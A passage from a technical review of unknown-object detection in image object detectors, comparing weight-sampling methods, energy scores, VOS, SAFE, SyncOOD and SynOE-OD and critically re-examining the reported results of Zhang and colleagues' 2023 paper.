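The softmax also shrinks the effect of variation in the logits when one class scores far above the others. Suppose the gap between the top two logits is 1 below its average in one sample and 1 above it in another. If the average gap is 0, the probabilities of one class are 0.27 and 0.73, and the disagreement is 0.11. If the average gap is 6, the weights are just as uncertain, but the probabilities are 0.993 and 0.999, and the disagreement is only 0.001. Disagreement therefore does little to expose confident mistakes, such as the giraffe labelled "horse" at 0.96, unless the samples differ enough to change the label.

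Measuring the variance of the logits or features directly would avoid this compression. It would not help if the zebra's features already resemble a horse's, and sampling only the last layers leaves those features the same in every sample. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on the 2022 benchmark's VOC task, dropout, SWAG and BayesOD had AUROCs of 57% to 65%, compared with 84% for the energy score.

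### YOLO and transformer detectors

SSD with VGG-16 is now an old design, and results on it may not carry over to newer detectors. YOLOv8 uses batch normalisation throughout, so dropout suits it poorly. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) instead uses stochastic depth, which randomly skips whole layers rather than single features. This suits networks already trained with stochastic depth, as many transformers are.

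*GroupEnsemble* (2026) estimates uncertainty without sampling weights. It applies to DETR-type detectors, in which a decoder turns each of a set of learned vectors, called queries, into one possible detection. It feeds the decoder several groups of queries at once and blocks attention between groups, so one pass gives several sets of detections. The groups share decoder weights, so their disagreement reflects their different queries and doesn't cover uncertainty about the rest of the network.

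*Ev-YOLO* (2026) trains YOLOv8 to output an amount of evidence for each class and box position, and uses it to calculate uncertainty in a single pass. On three driving datasets, its accuracy was broadly competitive with standard YOLOv8. Its position uncertainty separated correct from wrong detections, and did so better as conditions moved further from the training data. These results concern wrong detections and changed conditions. A confident, well-fitted box around an unknown object, such as a moose, could still have low position uncertainty.

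Few published studies have tested dropout, ensembles, SWAG or Laplace on objects of untrained classes with current YOLO or transformer detectors. Engineers trying weight sampling on one of these detectors would benefit from comparing it with the energy score or PLUM on the same boxes, since both need only a single pass.

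## Sampling weights around a pretrained detector

SWAG and the Laplace approximation both use the training data to estimate how far each weight could plausibly move. Zhang and colleagues' 2023 paper, the source of the last section's AUROCs for dropout, SWAG and BayesOD, proposes a method that skips this step. The method puts a Gaussian distribution around the weights of a trained detector, draws new weights from it, and scores the boxes that the altered detector returns. It needs no retraining or synthetic outliers, so it would suit an engineer who has only a trained detector and some known images for setting the threshold.

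### From trained weights to a score

The method starts with an ordinary Faster R-CNN trained on the known classes. The engineer chooses some of its layers, which Zhang and colleagues call Bayesian layers, and draws new weights θ for each of them:

θ ~ N(μ, Σ)

The mean μ is the layer's trained weights, and Σ is a covariance matrix. The other layers keep their trained weights. The altered detector runs on a photograph and returns boxes with logits, from which the energy E of each box follows as before. The final score is

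S = exp(−φ(E)) / (1 + exp(−φ(E)))

A box keeps its class name if S is at least γ, a threshold that typically accepts 95% of known detections. The function φ comes from VOS, where it is a small network trained partly on synthetic outliers. Zhang and colleagues have no outliers to train it on, so they fix it by hand. As long as φ increases with E, S ranks boxes in the reverse order of their energies, so AUROC and FPR95 are the same as for E alone. Any improvement over the plain energy score must then come from the sampled weights.

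In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues sample the weights of 52 convolutional layers, 49 of them in the ResNet-50 backbone. The known classes come from VOC or BDD100K, and the unknown objects come from COCO. They use 1,000 samples per test run and report standard deviations over 5 runs.

Because the noise starts in the backbone, the whole network has to run 1,000 times per photograph if each one needs 1,000 weight draws. At 0.05 seconds per pass, the speed of SSD in the dropout experiments, one photograph would take 50 seconds, and the 10,000 known test images of BDD100K would take nearly six days. The method saves training time but could be far too slow to use in a car.

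### Results with COCO unknowns

All figures are percentages.

| Method | FPR95, BDD100K | AUROC, BDD100K | FPR95, VOC | AUROC, VOC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain Faster R-CNN | 82.34 | 51.39 | 70.99 | 58.37 |
| Dropout | 78.64 | 53.12 | 72.19 | 57.14 |
| SWAG | 68.75 | 57.41 | 65.14 | 62.45 |
| BayesOD | 72.64 | 55.84 | 60.16 | 64.62 |
| Energy | 60.06 | 77.48 | 56.89 | 83.69 |
| VOS | 44.27 | 86.87 | 47.53 | 88.70 |
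| Plain, sampled weights | 73.42 ± 2.31 | 56.42 ± 1.25 | 66.15 ± 2.15 | 68.63 ± 2.45 |
| BayesOD, sampled weights | 64.15 ± 1.69 | 59.26 ± 0.93 | 58.14 ± 2.31 | 72.12 ± 1.63 |
| Energy, sampled weights | 56.42 ± 2.08 | 82.13 ± 1.18 | 54.80 ± 1.25 | 83.99 ± 0.81 |
| VOS, sampled weights | 43.45 ± 2.21 | 87.25 ± 1.08 | 46.55 ± 1.11 | 88.75 ± 0.60 |

Adding sampling to a method improves its mean result in all 16 comparisons, but the gains are much smaller for the stronger methods. AUROC rises by 5.0 and 10.3 points for the plain detector, by 4.7 and 0.3 for energy, and by 0.4 and 0.05 for VOS. All four gains over VOS are smaller than one standard deviation. Du and colleagues report that VOS's FPR95 varies by 2 to 3 points between training runs, so improvements of 0.8 and 1.0 points could easily be chance. These results give little support to Zhang and colleagues' expectation that the two methods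 would complement each other, with VOS covering aleatoric uncertainty and sampling covering epistemic uncertainty.

The clearest improvement over a strong score is for energy on BDD100K, where AUROC rises from 77.5% to 82.1%, a gain of almost four times the standard deviation. Methods that use a single pass can still do better on that task. Du and colleagues report 84.9% for the Mahalanobis distance, and nearest neighbours and PLUM did better still in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

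### The claimed gains over dropout

Zhang and colleagues claim in their abstract to lower FPR95 by up to 8.19 points and raise AUROC by up to 13.94. They describe these in the text as improvements over dropout, but the differences between the means in their table are smaller.

| | Dropout | Plain, sampled weights | Difference of means | Standard deviation | Claimed gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
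| FPR95, BDD100K | 78.64 | 73.42 | 5.22 | 2.31 | 7.53 |
| AUROC, BDD100K | 53.12 | 56.42 | 3.30 | 1.25 | 4.55 |
| FPR95, VOC | 72.19 | 66.15 | 6.04 | 2.15 | 8.19 |
| AUROC, VOC | 57.14 | 68.63 | 11.49 | 2.45 | 13.94 |

In every row, the claimed gain is the difference between the means plus one standard deviation, so it describes a run that was one standard deviation better than average. The gains to quote are the differences between the means, which are 6.04 and 11.49 points. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-aware Deep Learning Methods for Image Classification, Object Detection and Segmentation* (Zhang, 2025), repeats the larger claimed gains in its abstract.

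Dropout is also an easy method to beat here. On VOC it did worse than the plain detector on both measures.

SWAG is a stronger baseline, and it beats sampling on the plain detector in three of the four comparisons. Two of its leads, 1.0 point of AUROC on BDD100K and 1.0 point of FPR95 on VOC, are smaller than the standard deviations. SWAG is clearly better on FPR95 for BDD100K, by 4.7 points, while sampling is clearly better on AUROC for VOC, by 6.2 points. Because SWAG requires additional training, matching it without any would still be useful, if the AUROCs can be trusted.

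### A baseline 25 points too low

Zhang and colleagues (2023) report an FPR95 of 70.99% and an AUROC of 58.37% for the plain detector on VOC. Du and colleagues (2022) report the same FPR95 for softmax confidence on this task, but an AUROC of 83.45%. Lee and colleagues' re-run came close to both 2022 figures. On BDD100K, the plain detector's AUROC is 51.39% in the 2023 paper and 75.87% in the 2022 paper, while the FPR95 values differ by only 1.4 points.

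A check that needs no other paper also points to the AUROC as the odd number. The ROC curve shows, for every possible threshold, the share of known detections accepted (height) against the share of unknown ones accepted (horizontal position), and AUROC is the area under it. An FPR95 of x fixes one point on the curve, at height 0.95 and horizontal position x. If a less familiar score always means a greater chance that the object is unknown, the curve bends only one way. It then can't dip below the straight lines that join this point to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the area is at least

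0.475x + 0.975(1 − x) = 0.975 − 0.5x

For x = 0.7099 that is 62.0%, more than the reported 58.37%. All eight AUROCs for the plain detector, dropout, SWAG and BayesOD without the new method fall below this limit, and none of those for energy or VOS do. A real score can fall below the limit, for instance if one group of unknown objects gets the highest confidence. But it would be strange for all eight to do so when two other teams found nothing like it for softmax confidence. The 2023 figures may come from a score other than softmax confidence, or from an error in calculating AUROC.

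The discrepancy could reverse the main result, because the 68.63% from sampled weights is a gain of 10 points over 58.37% but a loss of 15 points from 83.45%. The low AUROCs for dropout, SWAG and BayesOD quoted in the previous section come from the same table, so they are weak evidence that those methods fail on unknown objects.

It is also unclear which score the plain detector with sampled weights uses. The formula for S uses energy, but energy with sampled weights has its own row. If the plain rows use softmax confidence or entropy, the formula doesn't describe them.

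Zhang and colleagues probably copied the energy and VOS baselines from the 2022 table, since all eight numbers match to the last digit, whereas the results with sampled weights come from their own runs. If their detector or their selection of COCO images differed slightly from the original, any resulting difference in scores would look like an effect of sampling. They give the size of the whole COCO collection, 123,287 images, many of which contain VOC classes, and don't mention the much smaller selection made for the benchmark.

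Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on image classification, where the baseline looks normal. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and six other image sets as unknowns, the plain classifier had an AUROC of 90.9% and an FPR95 of 51.0%. Sampling had an AUROC of 92.3 ± 2.2% and lowered FPR95 by about 3 points, to 48.3 ± 0.9%. SWAG had an AUROC of 92.9% and lowered FPR95 by about 13 points, to 38.3%.

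### Which layers to sample

Zhang and colleagues present being able to choose the layers as an advantage, because it lets an engineer decide which parts of the network should represent uncertainty. They compared five choices of layers on BDD100K, with unknown objects from COCO, and averaged the results over 3 runs.

| Sampled layers | FPR95 | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.34 | 51.39 |
| Convolutional, backbone | 73.73 | 56.14 |
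| Linear, backbone | 75.25 | 54.73 |
| Convolutional, backbone and head | 73.42 | 56.42 |
| Linear, backbone and head | 75.82 | 54.12 |
| All | 74.12 | 55.73 |

The five choices span 2.4 points of FPR95 and 2.3 of AUROC. In the main table, the convolutional layers of backbone and head alone had standard deviations of 2.31 and 1.25 between runs, so the comparison doesn't establish that any choice is better. (The means for that choice are identical in both tables, although one reportedly averages 5 runs and the other 3.)

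The row for sampling the backbone's linear layers is hard to interpret. A ResNet-50 has only one linear layer, its final ImageNet classifier, and a detector normally discards it. Sampling should therefore change nothing, yet the FPR95 is 7 points better than the baseline.

Each of the five choices lowers FPR95 by 6.5 to 8.9 points. Noise in 49 backbone layers affects a detector differently from noise in a few linear layers, so the similar gains suggest a shared cause other than the noise. For example, the sampled versions may use a different score from the baseline. Running the same code with the noise set to zero would test this, because it should reproduce the baseline exactly if the noise is the only difference.

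### A covariance without a value

The width of the Gaussian is the most important setting of the method, and Zhang and colleagues don't specify it. They write Σ with a hat, the usual sign for an estimate from data, but don't explain how to estimate it. VOS also estimates a covariance, using the feature vectors of many objects. A trained network supplies only one value per weight, which isn't enough to compute a spread.

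A full covariance matrix Σ would be impractical. A 3 by 3 convolution with 256 input and 256 output channels has 589,824 weights, so its covariance matrix would have about 174 billion distinct entries. Anyone repeating the experiment has to simplify Σ, most obviously to a single noise variance σ² shared by all weights, and then guess σ.

A wrong guess about the noise level could ruin the detector. If the noise in each layer is 1% as large as a typical weight, it adds noise variance of about 0.01% of the signal variance to the layer's output, which compounds to about 0.5% over 49 layers. With 10% noise, each layer adds 1%, which compounds to 63%. This rough calculation ignores the shortcuts that let signals skip layers in a ResNet, but it shows that a tenfold increase in noise can turn a negligible error into a serious one. Batch normalisation adds to the problem because its stored means and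 variances were computed with the original weights. Maddox and colleagues recalculated them for every SWAG sample, a step that Zhang and colleagues don't mention.

The sampling noise appears to be very small, because the reported mAP is the same with and without sampling, at 31.2% on BDD100K and 48.7% on VOC. These figures have no standard deviation. Either the sampled detectors find known objects almost exactly as well as the original, or Zhang and colleagues measured mAP with the original weights. If the noise is that small, its 10-point effect on AUROC is surprising.

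Zhang and colleagues justify the Gaussian shape by weight decay, which penalises large weights and acts as a prior. That prior is centred on zero and applies before training, so it doesn't determine how far a trained weight can move before the detector stops fitting the data.

They also call the distribution class-conditional, which fits the features in VOS, where dogs and buses have different means. Here, though, the mean is the trained weights for every class, and most layers use the same weights to process all classes.

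### The sampling rule keeps the wrong weights

Zhang and colleagues don't accept every draw. By their formula, the sampled weights must satisfy

(2π)^(−m/2) |Σ|^(−1/2) exp(−½ (θ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ − μ)) < ε

where m is the number of weights in the layer. The left side is the density of the Gaussian, which is highest at the trained weights, so the rule keeps draws that are far from them. The text around the formula has the opposite aim, a small ε so that the sampled weights "will not be too far away from the original value". A smaller ε in fact pushes them farther away.

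In VOS, Du and colleagues apply the same inequality to feature vectors, where it works as intended because an artificial outlier should lie at the edge of a class. Zhang and colleagues seem to have reused it for weights without reversing the sign.

In practice, the mistake may matter little. With equal noise σ on each of the m weights, a draw lies about σ√m from the trained weights, with a standard deviation of only 0.7σ. For the layer with 589,824 weights, the distance is 768σ, and the farthest of 1,000 draws is typically only 0.3% farther out. The distance therefore depends almost entirely on σ, and reversing the inequality wouldn't bring the draws noticeably closer.

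### Combining the samples

Zhang and colleagues' general description averages the predicted probabilities over T weight samples, but their score uses only one set of sampled weights. They don't explain whether to average the energies, average the probabilities first, or use the differences between samples. Noise in the backbone and the region proposal network also changes the boxes from one draw to the next, so the boxes need to be matched across draws, as in the dropout experiments.

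The reported AUROC on VOC has a standard deviation of 2.45 points across runs, which suggests that the runs did not simply average 1,000 draws. Averaging that many independent draws shrinks random variation by a factor of about 32 (√1000), so repeated runs should give almost the same AUROC. Perhaps the runs used separately trained detectors, or each run used far fewer than 1,000 draws per image.

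### What equal noise measures

The covariance affects more than the strength of the noise. In the last classification layer, as the previous section showed for the Laplace approximation, the logit wᵀz has variance zᵀSz, where S is the covariance of the class's weight vector w. With equal, independent noise on every weight, S = σ²I and the formula becomes

Var(wᵀz) = σ² ‖z‖²

The variance now depends only on the length of the feature vector z, so the training data affect it only through the network that computes z. A feature vector that points in a direction never seen in training gets the same variance as one of equal length whose direction matches those of thousands of dogs in the training data.

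A fitted posterior treats the two differently. Suppose the features have two dimensions, and the training objects vary a lot along the first but hardly at all along the second. The data might then determine the first weight with a precision (one over the variance) of 100, while the second weight has a precision of only 1.

| Feature vector | Length | Logit variance, fitted posterior | Logit variance, equal noise of 0.01 |
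| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 10² × 0.01 = 1 | 10² × 0.01 = 1 |
| (0, 10) | 10 | 10² × 1 = 100 | 10² × 0.01 = 1 |

With the fitted posterior, the logit's standard deviation is ten times as large for the unfamiliar vector as for the familiar one. Equal noise doesn't separate the two vectors, and a larger σ wouldn't help because it would raise both variances by the same factor.

With equal noise, the samples could even agree more on unknown objects than on ordinary ones. Unknown objects often have short feature vectors, which is one reason the energy score works, and equal noise produces less variance for shorter vectors. A single pass is also enough to compute the length of z, without any sampling.

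How the samples are combined matters just as much. Suppose the noise on each class is independent and every logit has variance v. For small v, the energy averaged over samples is approximately

E − (v/2)(1 − Σ_c p_c²)

Averaging therefore lowers the energy, especially when the probabilities are evenly split, and lower energy makes a box look more familiar. With two tied classes and v = 1, the average energy falls by about 0.2, but it hardly changes when the logits differ by 6. An ambiguous box moves towards the known side of the threshold, which is the opposite of what the method is meant to do.

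A fitted covariance makes this worse, because it gives unfamiliar boxes the largest v. With two tied classes and v = 100, the average energy falls by about 5, calculated exactly because the approximation fails for such a large v. A score benefits from a good covariance only if it rises with the spread between samples, as logit variance and the disagreement measure from the previous section do.

These formulas apply to the last layer. Noise in the backbone changes the features, and its effect on the energy is harder to predict.

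### A test of equal noise on every layer

A later method for image classifiers covers the whole network. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *TULiP*, a different team, prove a more general version of the squared-length result. If every weight gets independent noise of variance σ², then for small σ the expected squared change in the logits, divided by σ², approaches

Σ_c ‖∇_θ f_c‖²

where ∇_θ f_c contains the derivative of logit c with respect to every weight. With K classes and only the last layer sampled, this is K‖z‖², in agreement with the result above. For a deep network, it measures how sensitive the logits are to the weights.

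This sensitivity had an AUROC only slightly above 50% when used as an OOD score on a classifier trained on ImageNet, so equal noise on its own gave almost no information about whether an image was unfamiliar.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues therefore add a second term, which measures how much the logits change when all the weights move slightly farther in the direction from their average starting values to their trained values. They reason that the trained weights contain information about the training images, so a large change indicates a familiar input. Subtracting this term from the sensitivity raised AUROC by more than 15% on images very unlike the training data.

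The full method makes ten copies of the network by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight, and one more copy by moving the weights along the training direction. It uses the two terms to set how widely the ten predictions should spread, then averages their probabilities and takes the entropy of the average as the score. Unlike average energy, this score usually rises when the samples disagree.

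On ImageNet, *TULiP* raised the AUROC of ordinary entropy from 76.6% to 78.4% for unknown images similar to the training data and from 86.2% to 88.9% for very different ones. ASH, which simplifies a network's late features in a single pass, reached 95.7% on the very different images. Nobody appears to have tested *TULiP* on the boxes of an object detector.

### Fitting the noise to a frozen detector

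Another way to bring the training data back is to fit the covariance. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) does this for CenterPoint, which detects objects in three dimensions from laser scans. The method, MC-GLM, collects the gradients of the training loss at the trained weights and uses them to build a Laplace covariance, in the main experiments for the final layer only. It then shifts the weights by a tiny amount in 10 random directions drawn from this covariance, runs the detector each time, and divides the changes in the output by the size of the shift. The covariance of these changes approximates

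J Σ Jᵀ

where J contains the derivatives of the detector's outputs with respect to its weights. The original detector still supplies the boxes, so mAP can't change.

One scan takes 542 milliseconds, while computing the derivatives exactly for an average of 97 boxes takes 10,636 milliseconds. Storing the covariance of the final layer takes 173 megabytes for a 35-megabyte detector. An estimate from 5% of the training data worked nearly as well on two of the three quality measures.

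The experiments used driving scans from nuScenes and measured errors in the position and size of boxes, but did not test unknown classes. MC-GLM marked 40% of the inaccurate boxes as uncertain, compared with about 10% for dropout and 10 to 14% for the exact calculation. This gap is odd because MC-GLM is meant to approximate the exact calculation. The share MC-GLM marked also fell from 40% at a shift of 10⁻⁷ to 1% at 10⁻³. Ordinary 32-bit numbers carry about seven significant digits, so the output changes at the smallest shift may be partly rounding error.

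*Make Me a BNN* (Franchi, 2024) also starts from pretrained networks to obtain Bayesian uncertainty, and reports experiments on image classification. None of these later papers repeats the 2023 experiment on Faster R-CNN, and no independent replication seems to exist.

### Repeating the experiment on fixed boxes

A new test could avoid most of these problems by varying only the weights of the last classification layer in the public benchmark detector. The boxes and feature vectors then stay fixed, and zᵀSz gives the variance of each logit without drawing any weights. An engineer could compute this variance with equal noise and with a Laplace covariance, then compare both with plain energy on the same detections. The code should first reproduce an AUROC of about 83% for softmax confidence on VOC with COCO unknowns.

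The Laplace version may still share the weakness of the Mahalanobis distance on this layer. If it does no better than equal noise there, the next step would be to try a fitted covariance on the backbone, where distances between features worked best. Each sample would then need a new forward pass, and the method would have to beat PLUM, which uses the same backbone but needs only one pass.

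## Comparing with methods that use outliers or outside models

In Zhang and colleagues' 2023 table, weight sampling lowered the energy score's FPR95 on BDD100K from 60.1% to 56.4%. VOS, which trains on artificial outliers, reached 44.3%. If that gap is typical, detectors built without outliers are much worse at recognizing unknown objects.

Methods that use more than labelled examples of the known objects differ in what they add. Outlier exposure adds real photographs of other objects. SyncOOD and SynOE-OD add photographs edited by a generative model, while VOS and flow-based synthesis add synthetic feature vectors. SAFE adds slightly altered copies of the training photographs. Several methods from 2026 use a large pretrained model to assess each detection.

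### How VOS makes and uses its outliers

Du and colleagues designed VOS, short for virtual outlier synthesis, to run while the detector trains. It works on the feature vector h that the last layer turns into logits, which has 1,024 numbers in Faster R-CNN. For each class, VOS keeps a queue of vectors from 1,000 labelled objects, replacing old ones as training continues. From the queues it estimates a mean for each class and one covariance for all classes:

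μ_k = (1/N_k) Σ_(i in class k) h_i

Σ = (1/N) Σ_k Σ_(i in class k) (h_i − μ_k)(h_i − μ_k)ᵀ

The Mahalanobis distance uses the same Gaussian model to score detections. VOS uses it to generate vectors. It draws vectors v from the Gaussian of a class and keeps those with a density below a small limit ε:

(2π)^(−m/2) |Σ|^(−1/2) exp(−½ (v − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ_k)) < ε

Here m is the number of features. Densities in so many dimensions are tiny, so ε is hard to choose directly. Du and colleagues instead draw 10,000 vectors per class and keep the least likely one.

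That vector, the least likely of 10,000 draws from a Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions, lies about 34.7 standard deviations from the mean. An ordinary draw lies about 32 (√1024) standard deviations away, so the vector is only 8% farther out. This is deliberate, because an outlier just outside a class should place the boundary more tightly than one farther away.

The virtual outlier then passes through the last layer to get logits, and VOS computes its energy with a learned weight w_k for each class:

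E = −log Σ_k w_k exp(f_k)

A small network φ, with one hidden layer of 512 units, turns the energy into a single number. The uncertainty loss pushes this number up for outliers and down for known objects:

L_unc = mean over outliers of log(1 + exp(−φ(E))) + mean over known objects of log(1 + exp(φ(E)))

A known object with φ(E) = −2 adds 0.13 to its average, while an outlier with the same value adds 2.13. The detector minimises this loss, multiplied by a weight β, together with its usual losses for classification and box position.

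This smooth loss is a better starting point for implementing VOS than the simpler, error-counting loss from which Du and colleagues derive it. The inequalities in the simpler loss are reversed in the paper, so it would penalise outliers for having high energy.

Ordinary classification training leaves the level of the energy free, whereas the uncertainty loss ties low energy to known objects directly.

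At test time VOS needs one pass and no outliers. It scores a box with the formula that Zhang and colleagues later borrowed, but with a trained φ:

S = 1 / (1 + exp(φ(E)))

S is 0.88 for φ(E) = −2 and 0.12 for φ(E) = 2, so a more familiar object gets a higher score.

Virtual outliers enter just before the last layer, so they never pass through the backbone or the region proposal network. They can lower the detector's confidence in a box around an unknown object, such as a moose, but they can't make the detector produce a box if it misses the object.

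### Most outliers are worse than none

Du and colleagues kept the loss the same and changed the outliers, using VOC as the known data and COCO as the unknown data. The first row below shows results for the plain energy score on a detector trained without outliers.

| Outliers used in training | AUROC | mAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.7 | 48.7 |
| Blends of two known objects | 61.2 to 64.0 | 44.3 to 46.9 |
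| Known features with added noise | 66.7 to 68.0 | 48.6 to 48.7 |
| Rejected region proposals | 63.5 to 77.3 | 48.1 to 48.5 |
| Images from a generative adversarial network | 83.7 | 48.5 |
| Pure Gaussian noise as features | 86.0 | 48.5 |
| VOS | 88.7 | 48.9 |

Only two of these choices do better than using no outliers, and several score around 20 points lower. Rejected proposals often contain part of a known object, so a detector that trains on them as unknowns probably learns to reject partly visible known objects too. Pure noise, which doesn't require modelling the classes, gives nearly half the gain that VOS does.

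How a method uses its outliers also matters. When Du and colleagues assigned the virtual outliers to an extra class instead of using the uncertainty loss, FPR95 on VOC rose from 47.5% to 65.3%, which is worse than the 56.9% the energy score gets without any outliers.

Du and colleagues also used outlier exposure to train a detector on real outliers from OpenImages. Its AUROC was 90.2%, 1.5 points above that of VOS, whose standard deviation between runs is 1.2 points. This detector may have had an unfair advantage, because the overlap check they describe compares the outliers with the VOC classes but not with the COCO unknowns. It could therefore have been trained on some of the unknown objects used in the test, such as zebras.

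### One density for all classes

Kumar and colleagues object that VOS samples outliers for one class at a time. A vector that is unlikely for a dog may be likely for a sheep, and training would then treat an ordinary sheep as unknown.

With a single feature, an outlier drawn for one class could easily land among objects of another. If dogs have a mean of 0 and sheep a mean of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, the least likely of 10,000 draws for dogs lies about 3.9 from 0, and half the time it lands almost exactly on the sheep mean. With 1,024 features this is much less likely, because a random deviation hardly ever points toward another class. If the sheep mean is 10 standard deviations from the dog mean, a draw 34.7 standard deviations from the dog mean typically lies about 36 from the sheep mean, farther than most sheep do.

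That calculation assumes the features are Gaussian. Kumar and colleagues plotted the densities that VOS's Gaussians assign to VOC validation objects, background patches and synthetic outliers, and found that the three distributions overlap considerably.

Their own method, Flow Feature Synthesis, learns one density for the features of all classes together. It uses a normalizing flow, an invertible network f that maps feature vectors to a standard Gaussian. The density of a feature vector l is then

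p(l) = p_Gauss(f(l)) · |det J|

where J contains the derivatives of f. The determinant corrects for stretching. For example, if f halves a single feature, the value 4 maps to 2, where the standard Gaussian has density 0.054. The derivative is 0.5, so the density at 4 is 0.027.

To make an outlier, the method draws random vectors from the Gaussian, runs the flow backwards to turn them into features, and keeps the one with the lowest density. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, more draws improved detection up to a point and then made it worse, presumably because the chosen outlier was too far from any known object. Keeping more outliers from a batch of 200 draws also made detection worse, because some lay among the known objects. Kumar and colleagues report better detection than VOS, and faster training because the flow needs fewer draws.

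### Choosing real outliers with a posterior

POEM (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022), a method for image classifiers, also selects outliers near the boundary, but it takes them from a large collection of real photographs. Most photographs in such a collection are easy to tell from the known classes, so training on all of them wastes effort.

POEM fits a linear function wᵀz to the classifier's feature vectors z, with positive targets for known images and negative ones for outliers. It treats the fit as a Bayesian regression, which gives a Gaussian posterior over w in closed form. Each round then has four steps:

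1. Draw one w from the posterior.
2. Compute wᵀz for every photograph in the pool and choose those closest to 0.
3. Train the classifier on the known images and the chosen outliers, with a loss that separates their energies.
4. Update the posterior with the new features.

Suppose one draw of w gives a photograph a value of 0.1 and another gives it 2.0. POEM would probably choose the photograph in the first case but not in the second. The choices vary a lot from round to round while the posterior is wide, and less as evidence accumulates. This strategy is called Thompson sampling.

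POEM's posterior depends on the training data, unlike the equal noise that Zhang and colleagues' method seems to use. POEM also samples weights for a different purpose, to choose training examples, and it scores new images with a single pass. A version for detectors would need a pool of boxes around unknown objects, which is harder to collect than a pool of photographs.

### SAFE: a frozen detector with a trained add-on

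*SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) leaves the detector frozen and trains a small separate network to score its boxes. The scoring network uses the outputs of four convolutional layers in the ResNet-50 backbone, one from each stage. Each layer belongs to a residual connection, which lets signals bypass other layers, and feeds directly into batch normalisation. Wilson and colleagues reason that residual connections preserve differences between inputs, and that unfamiliar inputs produce abnormally large values after batch normalisation because they don't match its stored statistics.

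For every training photograph x, SAFE makes an altered copy:

x_alt = x + ε · sign(∇_x J)

J is the detector's loss, so each pixel's value changes by ε in the direction that increases the loss. With ResNet-50, ε is 8, presumably on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. SAFE finds the boxes on the clean image, pools features from the four layers inside each box for both the clean and altered images, and trains the scoring network to tell the two apart.

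SAFE uses no outside images, and an altered image of a dog still shows a dog. But the scoring network is trained on these altered images as examples of unknown objects, and Wilson and colleagues call them "synthetic outliers". SAFE therefore isn't strictly free of synthetic outliers, though it suits an engineer who can't retrain the detector.

Its settings may also have been chosen partly from test results. Wilson and colleagues recommend values of ε between 4 and 8 because these worked well on the benchmark's unknown objects, which an engineer wouldn't have. They used an ε of 1 for another backbone, RegNetX.

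SAFE lowers FPR95 sharply, to 32.6% on BDD100K with COCO unknowns and to 20.1% on VOC with OpenImages unknowns. On VOC with COCO unknowns, however, its AUROC is 80.3%, lower than the plain energy score's.

Checks by Lee and colleagues cast doubt on whether SAFE responds to unknown objects. They placed boxes on empty background in both sets of photographs, where a score for objects should get an AUROC of 50%. With BDD100K and COCO, SAFE's AUROC was 43 points away from 50%, about as far as on actual detections. In another check, they compared the COCO unknowns with known objects that also came from COCO photographs. SAFE's AUROC fell by 28 points, and a fall of that size from 78.6% would leave it at about the level of guessing. A network trained to detect faint changes in pixels may well also detect differences in how each collection's photographs were taken and compressed.

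The second check changed the AUROC of PLUM and VOS by less than 1 point, but VOS lost most of its lead in a separate test with all objects from COCO.

### SyncOOD: replacing objects in real scenes

*Can OOD Object Detectors Learn from Foundation Models?* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) also keeps the detector unchanged and trains a small classifier on its backbone features, but it makes more realistic outliers. Its method, SyncOOD, uses three pretrained models.

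GPT-4 first proposes objects that resemble a known class and would appear in similar places, such as mannequins and scarecrows for "person". Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then paints the new object into a training photograph inside the original object's bounding box. Finally, the Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines the new object, which gives a tighter box.

SyncOOD discards edits whose features are too similar to the original's, since those edits have often failed, or too different, since those tend to be distorted. Liu and colleagues tested what each part contributes on VOC, with unknown objects from COCO.

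| Training outliers | FPR95 | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full SyncOOD | 36.4 | 86.5 |
| Without the similarity filter | 39.3 | 85.5 |
| With the original boxes, not SAM's | 39.6 | 85.9 |
| Edited scenes without boxes | 48.0 | 82.4 |
| New pictures of single objects | 52.0 | 81.5 |

New pictures of single objects do worst even though they look good. Their backgrounds differ from those in the training photographs, so the classifier can use the background to tell the two apart. Changing the number of outliers made little difference, with an FPR95 of 37.8% for 2,000 outliers and 36.7% for 14,000.

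Liu and colleagues also ran SAFE on the same VOC detector. Its FPR95 was 50.9%, 14 points higher than SyncOOD's. The two methods use similar features and the same kind of classifier, so the gain comes from SyncOOD's better outliers, though some of it could come from traces that Stable Diffusion leaves in an image. Lee and colleagues' background checks would help settle this, but they did not include SyncOOD.

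### SynOE-OD: teaching the detector to draw the box

VOS, SAFE and SyncOOD all score boxes the detector has already predicted. SynOE-OD, introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026), instead trains the detector itself to find unknown objects. It adds a separate class for these objects, with training boxes like any other class.

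ChatGPT supplied a list of 90 objects that are unusual in a street, such as penguins, sofas and tyres. Stable Diffusion added them to driving scenes, either in place of known objects or on empty road. The main training set has 10,702 images with 82,197 known objects and 15,604 synthetic ones.

The generator doesn't always paint the requested object, so Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever a text prompt names, checks each edit. If it finds the new object, it tightens the box. If the generator painted another car instead of a penguin, the original image content and label are restored. If there is no object at all, the box is removed. The generator painted over 9,952 cars, and 1,307 of the replacements were also cars. Restoring their labels raised average precision (AP) for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%.

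The tighter boxes were essential for SynOE-OD. On RoadObstacle, a test set of small objects on roads, its AP for unknown objects was 46.9% with the refined boxes and 1.3% without them. Unrefined boxes worsened SyncOOD's FPR95 by only about 3 points. The difference is probably because SyncOOD uses a box only to collect features, whereas SynOE-OD learns to draw boxes from it. AP here averages over overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95, so a box of the wrong size can fail all of them.

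Missing labels also hurt detection. When Ilyas and colleagues left 2,741 synthetic objects in the images without labels, AP on RoadAnomaly, a set of street photographs from the web, fell from 26.0% to 20.0%. Removing the same objects from the images lowered it only to 25.8%. A detector learns to treat unlabelled objects as background, which here made it worse at detecting the new class.

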